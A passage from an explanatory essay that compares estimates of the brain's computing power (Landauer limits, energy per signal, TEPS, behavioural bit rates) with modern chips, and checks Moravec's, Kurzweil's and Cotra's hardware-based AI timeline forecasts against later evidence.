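Carlsmith's "limit method" starts from this figure. The figure is on the high side, because it assumes the brain spends all its energy erasing bits. Carlsmith cites a rough estimate that about 40% goes to upkeep, such as making proteins. A cold room wouldn't raise the limit, because the brain sheds its heat into blood and bone at body temperature.

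Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a limit more than twice as high, 1.6 × 10²². He uses the same 20 watts and states the same formula, but he puts the energy per bit at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is probably a slip, because the formula gives that value with the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693).

### Why erasures aren't FLOPs

An ordinary 8-bit addition turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. If the brain did arithmetic this way, its limit would be about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. According to one study, an efficient 8-bit multiplication erases 512 bits in total, which would lower the limit to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

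Nobody has shown that the brain does this kind of arithmetic, and the number of bits a process erases is a poor guide to how much work it takes. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Wallace with the example of factorising. Suppose a computer is given 8,633 and finds the two primes whose product it is, 89 and 97. Multiplying them gives 8,633 again, so no information is lost, and in principle the computer needn't erase any bits. Yet if the primes were hundreds of digits long, finding them would take an enormous number of operations by any method known for ordinary computers.

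Reversible computing takes advantage of this. A program that adds 58 and 23 can keep the 23 next to the answer, 81, so it can always work back to the 58. Programmers can convert any program into reversible steps, then run those steps backwards to undo the leftover numbers instead of erasing them. This takes a fairly manageable amount of extra memory and time. In theory, a machine built this way could do far more than 7 × 10²¹ operations per second on 20 watts. The energy limit therefore caps how many bits the brain could erase per second, which limits its operations only if those operations erase bits.

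Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. His main reason is that reversible steps save energy only in hardware that wastes almost none, and the brain appears to waste a great deal. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. One molecule of ATP, which cells use as fuel, releases about 25 kT, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of them a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the limit at no more than about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Signals in the brain also travel partly by diffusion, which always increases entropy.

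This argument is fairly convincing, but it hardly uses Landauer's principle, as Carlsmith acknowledges. It depends on a judgement about how much computing an energy-intensive biological event can do. But Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, told Carlsmith that some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible.

The limit is most useful for ruling out extreme estimates. Running 10¹¹ copies of the seven-layer network that imitates one cortical neuron would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If the neurons themselves did that much ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, they would erase at least 1.6 × 10²² bits per second, more than twice what the limit allows. Estimates of 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s are both under the limit, so it can't help choose between them.

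The brain may also erase far less than the limit allows. Sandberg cites a study of simple model neurons that lose about one bit of information per spike. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons each firing once a second would erase 10¹¹ bits per second, which would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts at Landauer's minimum.

### What a signal costs in energy

Physiologists can estimate how much energy a spike or a synaptic signal takes, and engineers can do the same for an operation on a chip.

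| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature, at least | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| One signal at a synapse | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| One 4-bit operation on a B200, at peak speed | 10⁻¹³ |
| One 64-bit operation on El Capitan | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One spike | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The physicist Karlheinz Meier calculated the brain figures, which Sandberg reports. The El Capitan figure comes from Sharma. For the B200, Sharma gives about 4 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, but dividing NVIDIA's peak rate by a power draw of about 1,000 watts gives only 9 × 10¹², or twice that if the chip skips zeros. The table uses 9 × 10¹².

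A synaptic signal therefore uses about a tenth as much energy as the B200's lowest-energy operation, but this leaves out most of the energy the brain uses. If we divide the brain's full 20 watts among 10¹⁴ signals a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, each signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about twice as much as the chip's operation. So if one 4-bit operation were enough to imitate a signal, a B200 at peak speed would be more energy-efficient than a brain.

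It couldn't run at peak speed on this job, though, because it would have to fetch a different synapse's strength from memory for almost every signal. The memory delivers about 1.6 × 10¹³ 4-bit numbers a second, so fetching each one takes about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. That is 300 times what the brain uses per signal, and nearly all of the difference comes from moving data.

Moving information takes a lot of energy in the brain too. William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation, which they define as a neuron combining its inputs, and 3.5 watts for communication, which includes sending spikes along fibres and releasing chemicals at synapses. By their estimates, communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation.

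If we count only the 0.1 watts that the cortex uses for computing, its Landauer limit falls to about 3 × 10¹⁹ erasures per second. That figure depends on where we draw the line between communication and computation, and a synapse that responds to some spikes but not to others is arguably doing both. Sharma cites Levy and Calvert to support his estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, but we can't infer how many operations the cortex performs from how it divides its power.

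In 1989, Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's computing rate directly from the energy it uses to send signals, an estimate Sandberg also describes. On insulated nerve fibres, a spike jumps from one gap in the insulation to the next, using about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per jump. Ten watts would power 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. Merkle took this to be roughly the number of synaptic operations and concluded that the brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. The weak step is equating jumps with operations, because a spike makes more jumps along a longer fibre even if it delivers the same signal to the same synapses.

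### Traversed edges per second

The communication method compares brains and computers by how fast they move information internally. The usual measure is traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard test, Graph500, a computer searches a huge random network of points joined by links, or edges. It starts at one point and works outwards along the links until it has found every point it can reach. The search needs little arithmetic, so the score depends mostly on how quickly the machine moves data.

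AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each signal at a synapse as one traversal. This gives the brain between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Multiplying gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. (Its text quotes the mean ratio, 1.7, but the calculation uses the median. The choice changes the result by about 12%.)

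The brain's TEPS is the same count of signals that the mechanistic method uses. The conversion replaces Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per signal with 530, a number that comes from supercomputers rather than synapses. The result is therefore not an independent check on the mechanistic estimates.

AI Impacts says it hasn't investigated whether brains are likely to share this ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS. The ratio differs even among more recent supercomputers. Japan's Fugaku, which ran the mouse cortex simulation, reaches 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on LINPACK and about 2 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, or 2,200 FLOP/s per TEPS. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reaches three times as many FLOP/s but only about 3 × 10¹³ TEPS, or 45,000 FLOP/s per TEPS. Using Frontier's ratio would raise the estimate for the brain to between 8 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

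The ratio also changes with software. Fugaku's TEPS score roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, mostly because programmers improved the search. Modern search programs skip many links that the score still counts. A brain is even less likely to match a supercomputer's ratio, because it stores synaptic strengths where it uses them, while a computer has to move numbers between its memory and arithmetic circuits.

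Christiano suggested to Carlsmith a different comparison, between communication in the brain and in NVIDIA's V100 chip. Assuming about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that the brain sends 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100 moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If the brain is no better than the V100 at communication, a natural first guess is that it is no better at computation, which would put it at or below the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

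The same reasoning applied to memory gives a very different answer. Storing a byte for each synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts little weight on either comparison.

He finds it more promising to ask how evolution would have divided the brain's energy between computing and communication. A brain that could do the equivalent of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but could move no more data than Christiano estimates, would probably leave much of its computing capacity idle. It would have worked better if it used some of its computing energy for communication instead. This counts against very high estimates without requiring an exact ratio, though it assumes that evolution could have shifted energy from one to the other.

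### Ten bits a second

Another way to rate a person is by how much information their actions carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put this at about 10 bits per second.

One of their examples is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Another example, blindfolded speedcubing, removes most of the movement. A contestant studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 2⁶⁵, so remembering one takes 65 bits. A record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube, which makes 11.8 bits per second.

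Psychologists have measured such rates since the 1950s. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, William Hick found in 1952 that people's reaction times rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices. Each doubling of the choices adds one bit of information and the same delay, so the rate stays constant. Zheng and Meister's table lists rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

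The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. Zheng and Meister estimate that each colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so six million of them can transmit 1.6 billion, about 100 million times the rate of the person's behaviour. A single neuron in the cortex can carry around 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour.

The low figure depends on what counts as a different action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that when someone types, pressing a different key changes the text and so adds information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. A pianist would need a different calculation because the force matters.

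In a 2025 reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected more broadly that the estimate leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control that keeps people upright and lets them handle objects. The typist's back and shoulder muscles constantly correct her posture, and none of those corrections appear in the text.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but mainly as a way of learning. They cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to lines that covered a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to only about 2 bits of information (log₂(180/40)). This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the brain silently stores everything it sees. It doesn't answer the objection about balance, because a correction to balance can use information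 that the brain forgets a moment later. The figure of 10 bits per second is best read as the rate at which people make deliberate choices in a defined task.

Neither reading lowers the estimate of the computing needed to replace a brain, because a small output can take a lot of computing to produce. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces five bits. Deep Blue, running at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, could take three minutes and execute more than 500 trillion instructions to produce the same five bits.

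### A brain, a chip and a supercomputer

The table below puts these measures side by side. It uses Fugaku because the machine has published scores for both FLOP/s and TEPS.

| | Human brain | NVIDIA B200 | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ to replace it | 3.7 × 10¹³ at 64 bits, 9 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ at 64 bits |
| TEPS | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | about 5 × 10¹⁰ | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
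| Memory, bytes | 6 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Power, watts | 20 | 1,000 | 30 million |
| Output, bits per second | about 10 | about 15,000 | no standard figure |

The table's TEPS figure for the B200 comes from its predecessor, the H100. In 2025, 8,192 H100s together reached 410 trillion TEPS. The brain's memory is calculated from an assumed five bits for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and its bandwidth from an assumed one byte read per signal. The B200's output is based on NVIDIA's claim that eight of the chips running DeepSeek's R1 can together write 30,000 tokens a second. At four characters per token and one bit per character, the rate also used for the typist, each chip produces about 15,000 bits per second.

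Whether the brain or the B200 ranks higher changes from row to row. The chip reaches Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in some number formats but not others. The brain is ahead by a factor of at least 360 on TEPS and at least 300 on memory. The chip is ahead by a factor of 1,500 on written output.

Dividing by power changes the comparison again. The brain and Fugaku have similar TEPS, but the brain has at least 100,000 times as many per watt. For text alone, however, the B200 produces about 15 bits per joule, compared with half a bit for a person. Counting the energy used by cooling and the rest of the server would narrow that gap but not close it.

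The order within a row can also depend on which estimate is used. Christiano's estimate of the traffic between neurons, 10¹¹ bytes per second, would put the brain's bandwidth below the B200's instead of above it. For memory, Zheng and Meister argue that a brain never needs to store close to its maximum capacity. A century of learning at 10 bits per second comes to less than 4 billion bytes, and the human genome adds less than another billion. The B200 could store almost 40 times that total. Their figure assumes that all learning passes through the 10-bit-per-second channel, so Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection may apply here too if practising a movement stores more information than deliberate choices reveal.

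### One axis or several

Carlsmith calls computing power "multidimensional" and warns that his FLOP/s estimates can't show whether a particular computer could replace a brain. This suggests comparing whole profiles, like the columns of the table, instead of single points on a chart.

How a computer compares with the brain can depend heavily on which resource is measured. Suppose a simple model of the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one signal a second, and uses one byte per synapse and one 8-bit operation per signal. A single B200 does 45 times as much arithmetic as the model needs. But reading the synaptic strengths would take 13 B200s, storing them would take more than 500, and following the links would take about 2,000 at the H100's TEPS rate. A chart of FLOP/s would place one chip far above this model, although running the model would take a large cluster. The estimate of 2,000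 may be too high, because the brain's wiring is more local than a random network and a program could keep neighbouring neurons on the same chip. But storing the synaptic strengths would still take hundreds of chips.

A single axis still has advantages. Nobody measured TEPS or memory bandwidth for the machines of 1900 or 1950, so a profile can't cover the history that Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to show. A profile also doesn't give an overall order when its rows give different rankings, and anyone who wants a date has to combine them.

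The brain's column also contains less information than its six rows suggest. The FLOP/s, TEPS and bandwidth figures all start from the same count of signals at synapses, and the memory figure uses the same count of synapses. If neuroscientists found that the average firing rate was ten times higher than assumed, the FLOP/s, TEPS and bandwidth figures would all rise.

The profile is a better guide than a single axis to whether a computer could replace a brain, because the computer has to meet every requirement at once. Once someone has written the program, a single axis can work if it shows the program's running time. Fugaku takes 32 seconds to simulate one second of mouse cortex, and that figure includes arithmetic, memory and communication. Nobody can give a comparable figure for replacing a human brain until a program exists that does the job.

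## What the crossing dates predict and how they have fared

Moravec and Kurzweil gave dates without waiting for such a program. They worked out how many doublings separated existing hardware from the brain's estimated computing power, then how long those doublings would take. Kurzweil's formula predicted that $1,000 would buy an insect's level of computing in 2001 and a human's in 2023. Both years have passed, so we can check the dates against the hardware people could buy and what machines can do.

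### How an error in the mark becomes an error in years

If the performance of hardware doubles every D years, a brain mark that is wrong by a factor of f moves the crossing date by

D × log₂ f years

Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to replace a brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans four factors of ten. Each factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the whole range is about 13.3 doublings.

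| Doubling time | Shift for a factor of 10 | Shift from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 16 months | 4.4 years | 18 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 27 years |
| 4 years | 13 years | 53 years |

Piekniewski describes the defence that a wrong label shifts the crossing date by only a year or two. With a one-year doubling time, the fastest in the table, two years covers an error of only a factor of four. The defence fails because the brain mark is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

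A weaker version of the argument is sound. The date depends on the logarithm of the mark, so an enormous error in the mark produces only a moderate error in the date. Someone who only wants to know whether hardware will reach the human level this century can therefore tolerate a poor estimate. But on Kurzweil's formula, a mark of 10¹³ gives 2013 and a mark of 10¹⁷ gives 2026, and a 13-year difference matters to anyone making plans.

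Some estimates of the mark are also far outside Carlsmith's range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. With a two-year doubling time, that difference alone delays the crossing by 33 years or more. They give an 80% chance that AI will need computing power within four powers of ten of the brain's, in either direction, a range that spans 53 years at the same rate. They also expect hardware to improve by no more than about a factor of 100 in 15 years. Largely for these reasons, they give only a 16% chance that AI able to replace a human worker will run for less than 25 dollars an hour by 2043, even if somebody has invented the necessary software.

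### What 1,000 dollars buys

NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for personal computers, at 999 dollars in January 2025. Its peak speeds are roughly these:

| Number format | Peak FLOP/s | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 9 × 10¹¹ | 1/110 | 1/11,000 |
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | about half | 1/180 |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 times | 1/22 |
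| 4-bit | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 9 times | 1/11 |

The card needs a computer to run it, and shops have often charged more than its launch price, but doubling the cost would only halve these figures.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* put the human date at 2023, and hardware missed it in every number format. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the start of 2025, which is 55 times the RTX 5080's speed at 4 bits and about 900 times its speed at 32 bits. Hardware is very unlikely to have reached Kurzweil's mark for the human brain by late 2026, because that would take an elevenfold improvement even at 4 bits. The RTX 4080 Super, which sold for the same price a year before the 5080, was only about 7% slower in 32-bit arithmetic.

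Kurzweil's earlier dates did better. His formula gives 4.5 billion calculations per second for the insect in 2001, and a desktop computer from that year with a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 peaked at about 6 billion 32-bit operations per second. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so scaling his human mark by neuron count gives about 8 × 10¹² calculations per second, which the formula predicts for 2013. A 599-dollar graphics card reached that speed at 32 bits in 2016. The hardware was on time for the insect, three years late for the mouse and later still for the human, as we would expect if the curve bends upward and real progress doesn't.

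Moravec's dates for the hardware look better. Moravec recalls predicting in the 1980s that a 10,000-dollar computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by 2020 or 2030. NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti passed that speed in 2017 for 699 dollars, counting 32-bit operations. In the 1990s he raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ and predicted that a 1,000-dollar machine would meet it by about 2030. The RTX 5080 already exceeds 10¹⁴ operations per second at 8 bits and reaches more than half that at 32 bits. However, Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions, and a graphics card reaches its peak speed only on programs that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

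The two NVIDIA cards also show how much the measured growth rate depends on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the 5080 does about 3.5 times as much per dollar as the 1080 Ti did nearly eight years earlier, a doubling time of more than four years. Counting 32-bit operations for the older card and 4-bit operations for the newer one raises the improvement to about 56-fold and shortens the doubling time to 16 months, which matches the rate in Kurzweil's latest book. Two cards are a small sample, and general inflation accounts for some of the slow growth at 32 bits, but most of the difference between the two rates comes from switching to an easier calculation.

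That switch is legitimate if 4-bit arithmetic is enough to do what the brain does. If 32-bit numbers are needed, progress per dollar has been slow, and Carlsmith's range for the brain spans about half a century of progress at that rate.

### Can a machine do what a bee does?

Shop prices can show whether hardware reached a certain speed on time, but Piekniewski tests whether machines that fast can do what the matching animal does. If a 1,000-dollar computer matched an insect brain in 2001, he argues, we should by now have machines that do what insects do. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, recognise the right kind of flower, collect nectar, find its way back to the hive without satellite navigation, and repeat the trip many times a day. A military drone with the same abilities could fly to enemy territory, choose a target, attack it and return to base by itself. Armies at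 war would badly want one, yet he wrote that in November 2024 the closest drones in Ukraine were flown by remote control. He concluded that Kurzweil's date was at least 23 years too early.

Remote control is weaker evidence than he suggests. An army may want a person to choose targets even when a machine could do it, for legal reasons or because mistakes are so serious. By 2025 Ukrainian forces were also using drones that could follow a target on their own for the last stretch of a flight, once an operator had picked it out, so jamming the radio link no longer stopped the attack.

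Civilian machines do other parts of the bee's job. Since 2016 the company Zipline has run aircraft in Rwanda that fly tens of kilometres, drop medical supplies and return without a pilot steering them. The aircraft rely on satellite navigation and planned routes, which the bee doesn't have. In 2024 Tom van Dijk and colleagues at Delft University of Technology flew a 56-gram drone that found its way back along a route of up to 100 metres by comparing what it saw with a few stored images, a method inspired by insects. In April 2025 another Delft drone beat champion human pilots in a race in Abu Dhabi, using one camera and an onboard computer, but it followed a marked course and didn't have to search for anything at the end.

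None of these machines does everything a bee does, so Piekniewski's verdict for 2024 looks right, although the gap is narrower than his example suggests. The racing drone's computer, a Jetson Orin NX, has an advertised peak of 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, more than 20,000 times Kurzweil's level for an insect. Either matching an insect's brain takes far more computing than Kurzweil thought, or engineers still don't know how to write software that does what a bee's brain does, and the test can't show which.

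Moravec's own comparisons have the same weakness. In 2004 he was working on vehicles that steered themselves by sight using about a billion operations per second, which he called "about the brainpower of a guppy". The vehicles could find their way around a building, but a guppy also finds food, avoids predators and courts other guppies, so equal computing power didn't give them equal abilities.

Piekniewski then argues that we shouldn't expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s, a date reached by adding the insect's 23-year delay to the human date of 2023. This assumes that machines will match insects, mice and people in the chart's order, each with about the same delay. Machines haven't followed that order. Language models can translate, pass law examinations and write working programs, none of which any insect or mouse can do, while robots still struggle with things that bees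 do easily. The delay in matching insects is therefore poor evidence of how long the delay in matching people will be.

### Hardware, software and what would refute the chart

A defender of the chart can answer Piekniewski that the dates apply only to hardware. Kurzweil did write that hardware wasn't sufficient, and on this reading a machine with a bee's computing power but no bee-like software doesn't contradict his predictions.

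On that reading, only price lists can test the chart. They contradicted the human date, but a failure to build an artificial bee could never count against the chart. The chart is also much less interesting on that reading, since people look at the brain marks to find out when machines will do what brains do. To predict that, the chart needs a limit on how long the software will take. With a ten-year limit, for instance, the insect forecast would have failed in 2011. Without a limit, machines' lack of ability could never refute the chart, because the software could still arrive later.

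Kurzweil does in effect set such a limit for humans, because his dates of 2023 for the hardware and 2029 for the Turing test leave six years for the software. He also has a 20,000-dollar bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the test by 2029, so he can clearly lose. But winning wouldn't show that the mark of 10¹⁶ operations per second was right, because a machine might pass with far fewer or need far more.

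Many of Kurzweil's other forecasts are harder to check. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that most of them have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In 2005, for example, Kurzweil predicted that computers would disappear by 2010, meaning they would be small enough to build into clothing and other everyday things. Rennie pointed out that if the spread of smartphones counts as success, the prediction had already come true when Kurzweil made it. Kurzweil scored his own 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct. These forecasts were about products and society, so they don't directly test the brain marks, but they are a good reason to settle what counts as success before a date arrives.

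Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen accepted that hardware would keep improving but doubted that software would keep pace, as AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes. To write software as capable as a person, he argued, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or create something equivalent from scratch. He thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next stage turns out to be. Copying a brain needs much of the same knowledge, since a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. He expected the brake to slow AI research too, which didn't seem to him to be speeding up.

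AI Impacts judged that Allen hadn't given enough evidence to settle whether progress was too slow. His view of neuroscience has held up fairly well, since researchers still can't reproduce everything a worm with 302 neurons does. His view of AI research has held up much worse. He seems to have assumed that people have to understand an ability before they can program it. Machine learning gets around this by adjusting a network's parameters until it performs well. The people who train a language model mainly need data and computing power, and they can't explain most of what the model has learned.

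Moravec's view is that computing power sets the pace of AI. When he was a student in the early 1970s, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec found that the department's computer was too slow even for simple stereo vision in real time, and concluded that matching a whole nervous system was far out of reach. In 1974 he suggested connecting a million of Intel's new processors to reach a trillion operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build this machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could then use it to develop the software.

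Progress over the last fifteen years fits Moravec's view better than McCarthy's. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the current boom in 2012, used a type of network from the 1980s. Its designers could train a large one because they had two graphics cards and a million labelled photographs. Better methods have also mattered. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the computing used to train leading models grows about 3.6-fold a year, while better methods make each operation about three times as useful each year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware and spending would then account for a little over half of the progress and ideas for the rest. The two are hard to separate because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work.

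### How much computing a lifetime of learning takes

The brain marks on the charts cover only the running of a brain. An adult brain has also spent decades learning, and a computer has to get its abilities from somewhere too. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out the size of this extra cost. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, that makes

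10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A computer running at the brain mark would therefore need 32 years to do as much computing as the brain does while learning. Finishing in four months would take about a hundred such computers.

Developers have already trained large models with well over this total. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime total. Even if the brain mark were 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime would come to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

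Grok 4 couldn't do everything a 32-year-old can, so a lifetime's worth of computing hasn't been enough to match a person. Cotra had expected this, mainly because artificial networks need much more experience than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens of text, which a person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution that a network has to learn, such as roughly what a face looks like.

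She allowed for all this by setting the most likely requirement about a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, with a wide margin on both sides. She still gave only a 5% chance that a lifetime was the right starting point. She argued that if the requirement were that low, some company would probably have spent the money already, since AlphaStar used 10²³ FLOP and cost only about a million dollars to train.

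### Cotra's forecast

The lifetime was one of six starting points, or "anchors", from which Cotra estimated when people would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computing as a brain does by age 32, adjusted upward | 5% |
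| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain, learning from examples that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with examples that last hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with examples that last months or years | 15% |
| Genome | The same amount of computing per second, but only as many parameters as the human genome could hold | 10% |
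| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. A network that predicts the next word finds out immediately, while one that runs a company may have to wait a year. For the neural-network anchors, the cost of training is

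FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose a network uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and needs 10¹³ examples. Training it takes 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts a second and nearly 10³⁴ if each lasts a day. Cotra's middle estimates for these anchors ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

The number of examples also depends on the brain mark, because a network that does more computing usually has more parameters and needs more data to set them. By her account, raising the mark tenfold raises the computing needed for training about a hundredfold. An error in the mark affects both the computing per example and the number of examples, so the crossing date for training is much more sensitive to it than Kurzweil's date for running a brain.

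The evolution anchor, the oddest of the anchors, is the total computation done by animal nervous systems over their history. Cotra estimated that for most of that time the typical animal was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and did 10⁴ FLOP/s. She assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. She meant this mostly as a very high figure that would probably be enough.

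She then estimated how fast spending, hardware and training methods would improve. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) summarises the model's result as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

The framework also compared existing programs with animals. It implied that the models of 2020 should be well below mice and "only somewhat more capable than bees", which Cotra found consistent with what she saw. It is hard to say what evidence would have contradicted this, since GPT-3 could write a passable essay but no program could forage like a bee.

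### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued about such forecasts since the 1990s, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He thought they used computing just as differently, and that people took the computing comparison seriously only because they knew less about it.

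Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need given what they know. Only the first is easy to graph, and Moravec forecast it well but still couldn't predict when AI would arrive. Because knowledge mostly accumulates, estimates of the hardware needed tend to be too high when they are based on today's methods. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a quite different method that needed less computation long before 2050.

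Cotra accounted for better methods by assuming that the computing needed for a given result halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that this couldn't be right for the past. It would mean that someone using 2006 methods could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing, and he didn't believe that. He also noted that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about thirty years away, and that Cotra had done the same.

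In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the report, as a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. He argued that if people can afford to train a brain-sized network by a certain year, they will probably have transformative AI by then, through that route or a cheaper one. Carlsmith used the same reasoning with the bricks. It also partly answers the point about watts, because there is at least an argument that a brain's worth of computing would be enough, and there is none for 20 watts.

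An upper limit holds only if the expensive route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it did. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that the design behind the GPT models, scaled up to brain size, would stop improving at about the level of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design probably would work, given decades to refine it. He also defended Moravec, whose 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 he found impressively good for a prediction made so far ahead, when most people ignored the subject.

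In a later post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky wrote that he believed Open Philanthropy and its allies had relied on dates that were too late, including Cotra's, when deciding what to fund. Cotra's report carried a notice that it was unfinished and didn't represent Open Philanthropy's view.

### What AI progress since 2020 supports

Cotra's forecast hasn't strictly failed, because its median date of 2050 hasn't arrived and a median allows for earlier or later dates. But Alexander, who defends much of her work, thinks 2050 is no longer plausible as the main date, and he puts the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. In 2022, Cotra herself moved her estimate to 2040.

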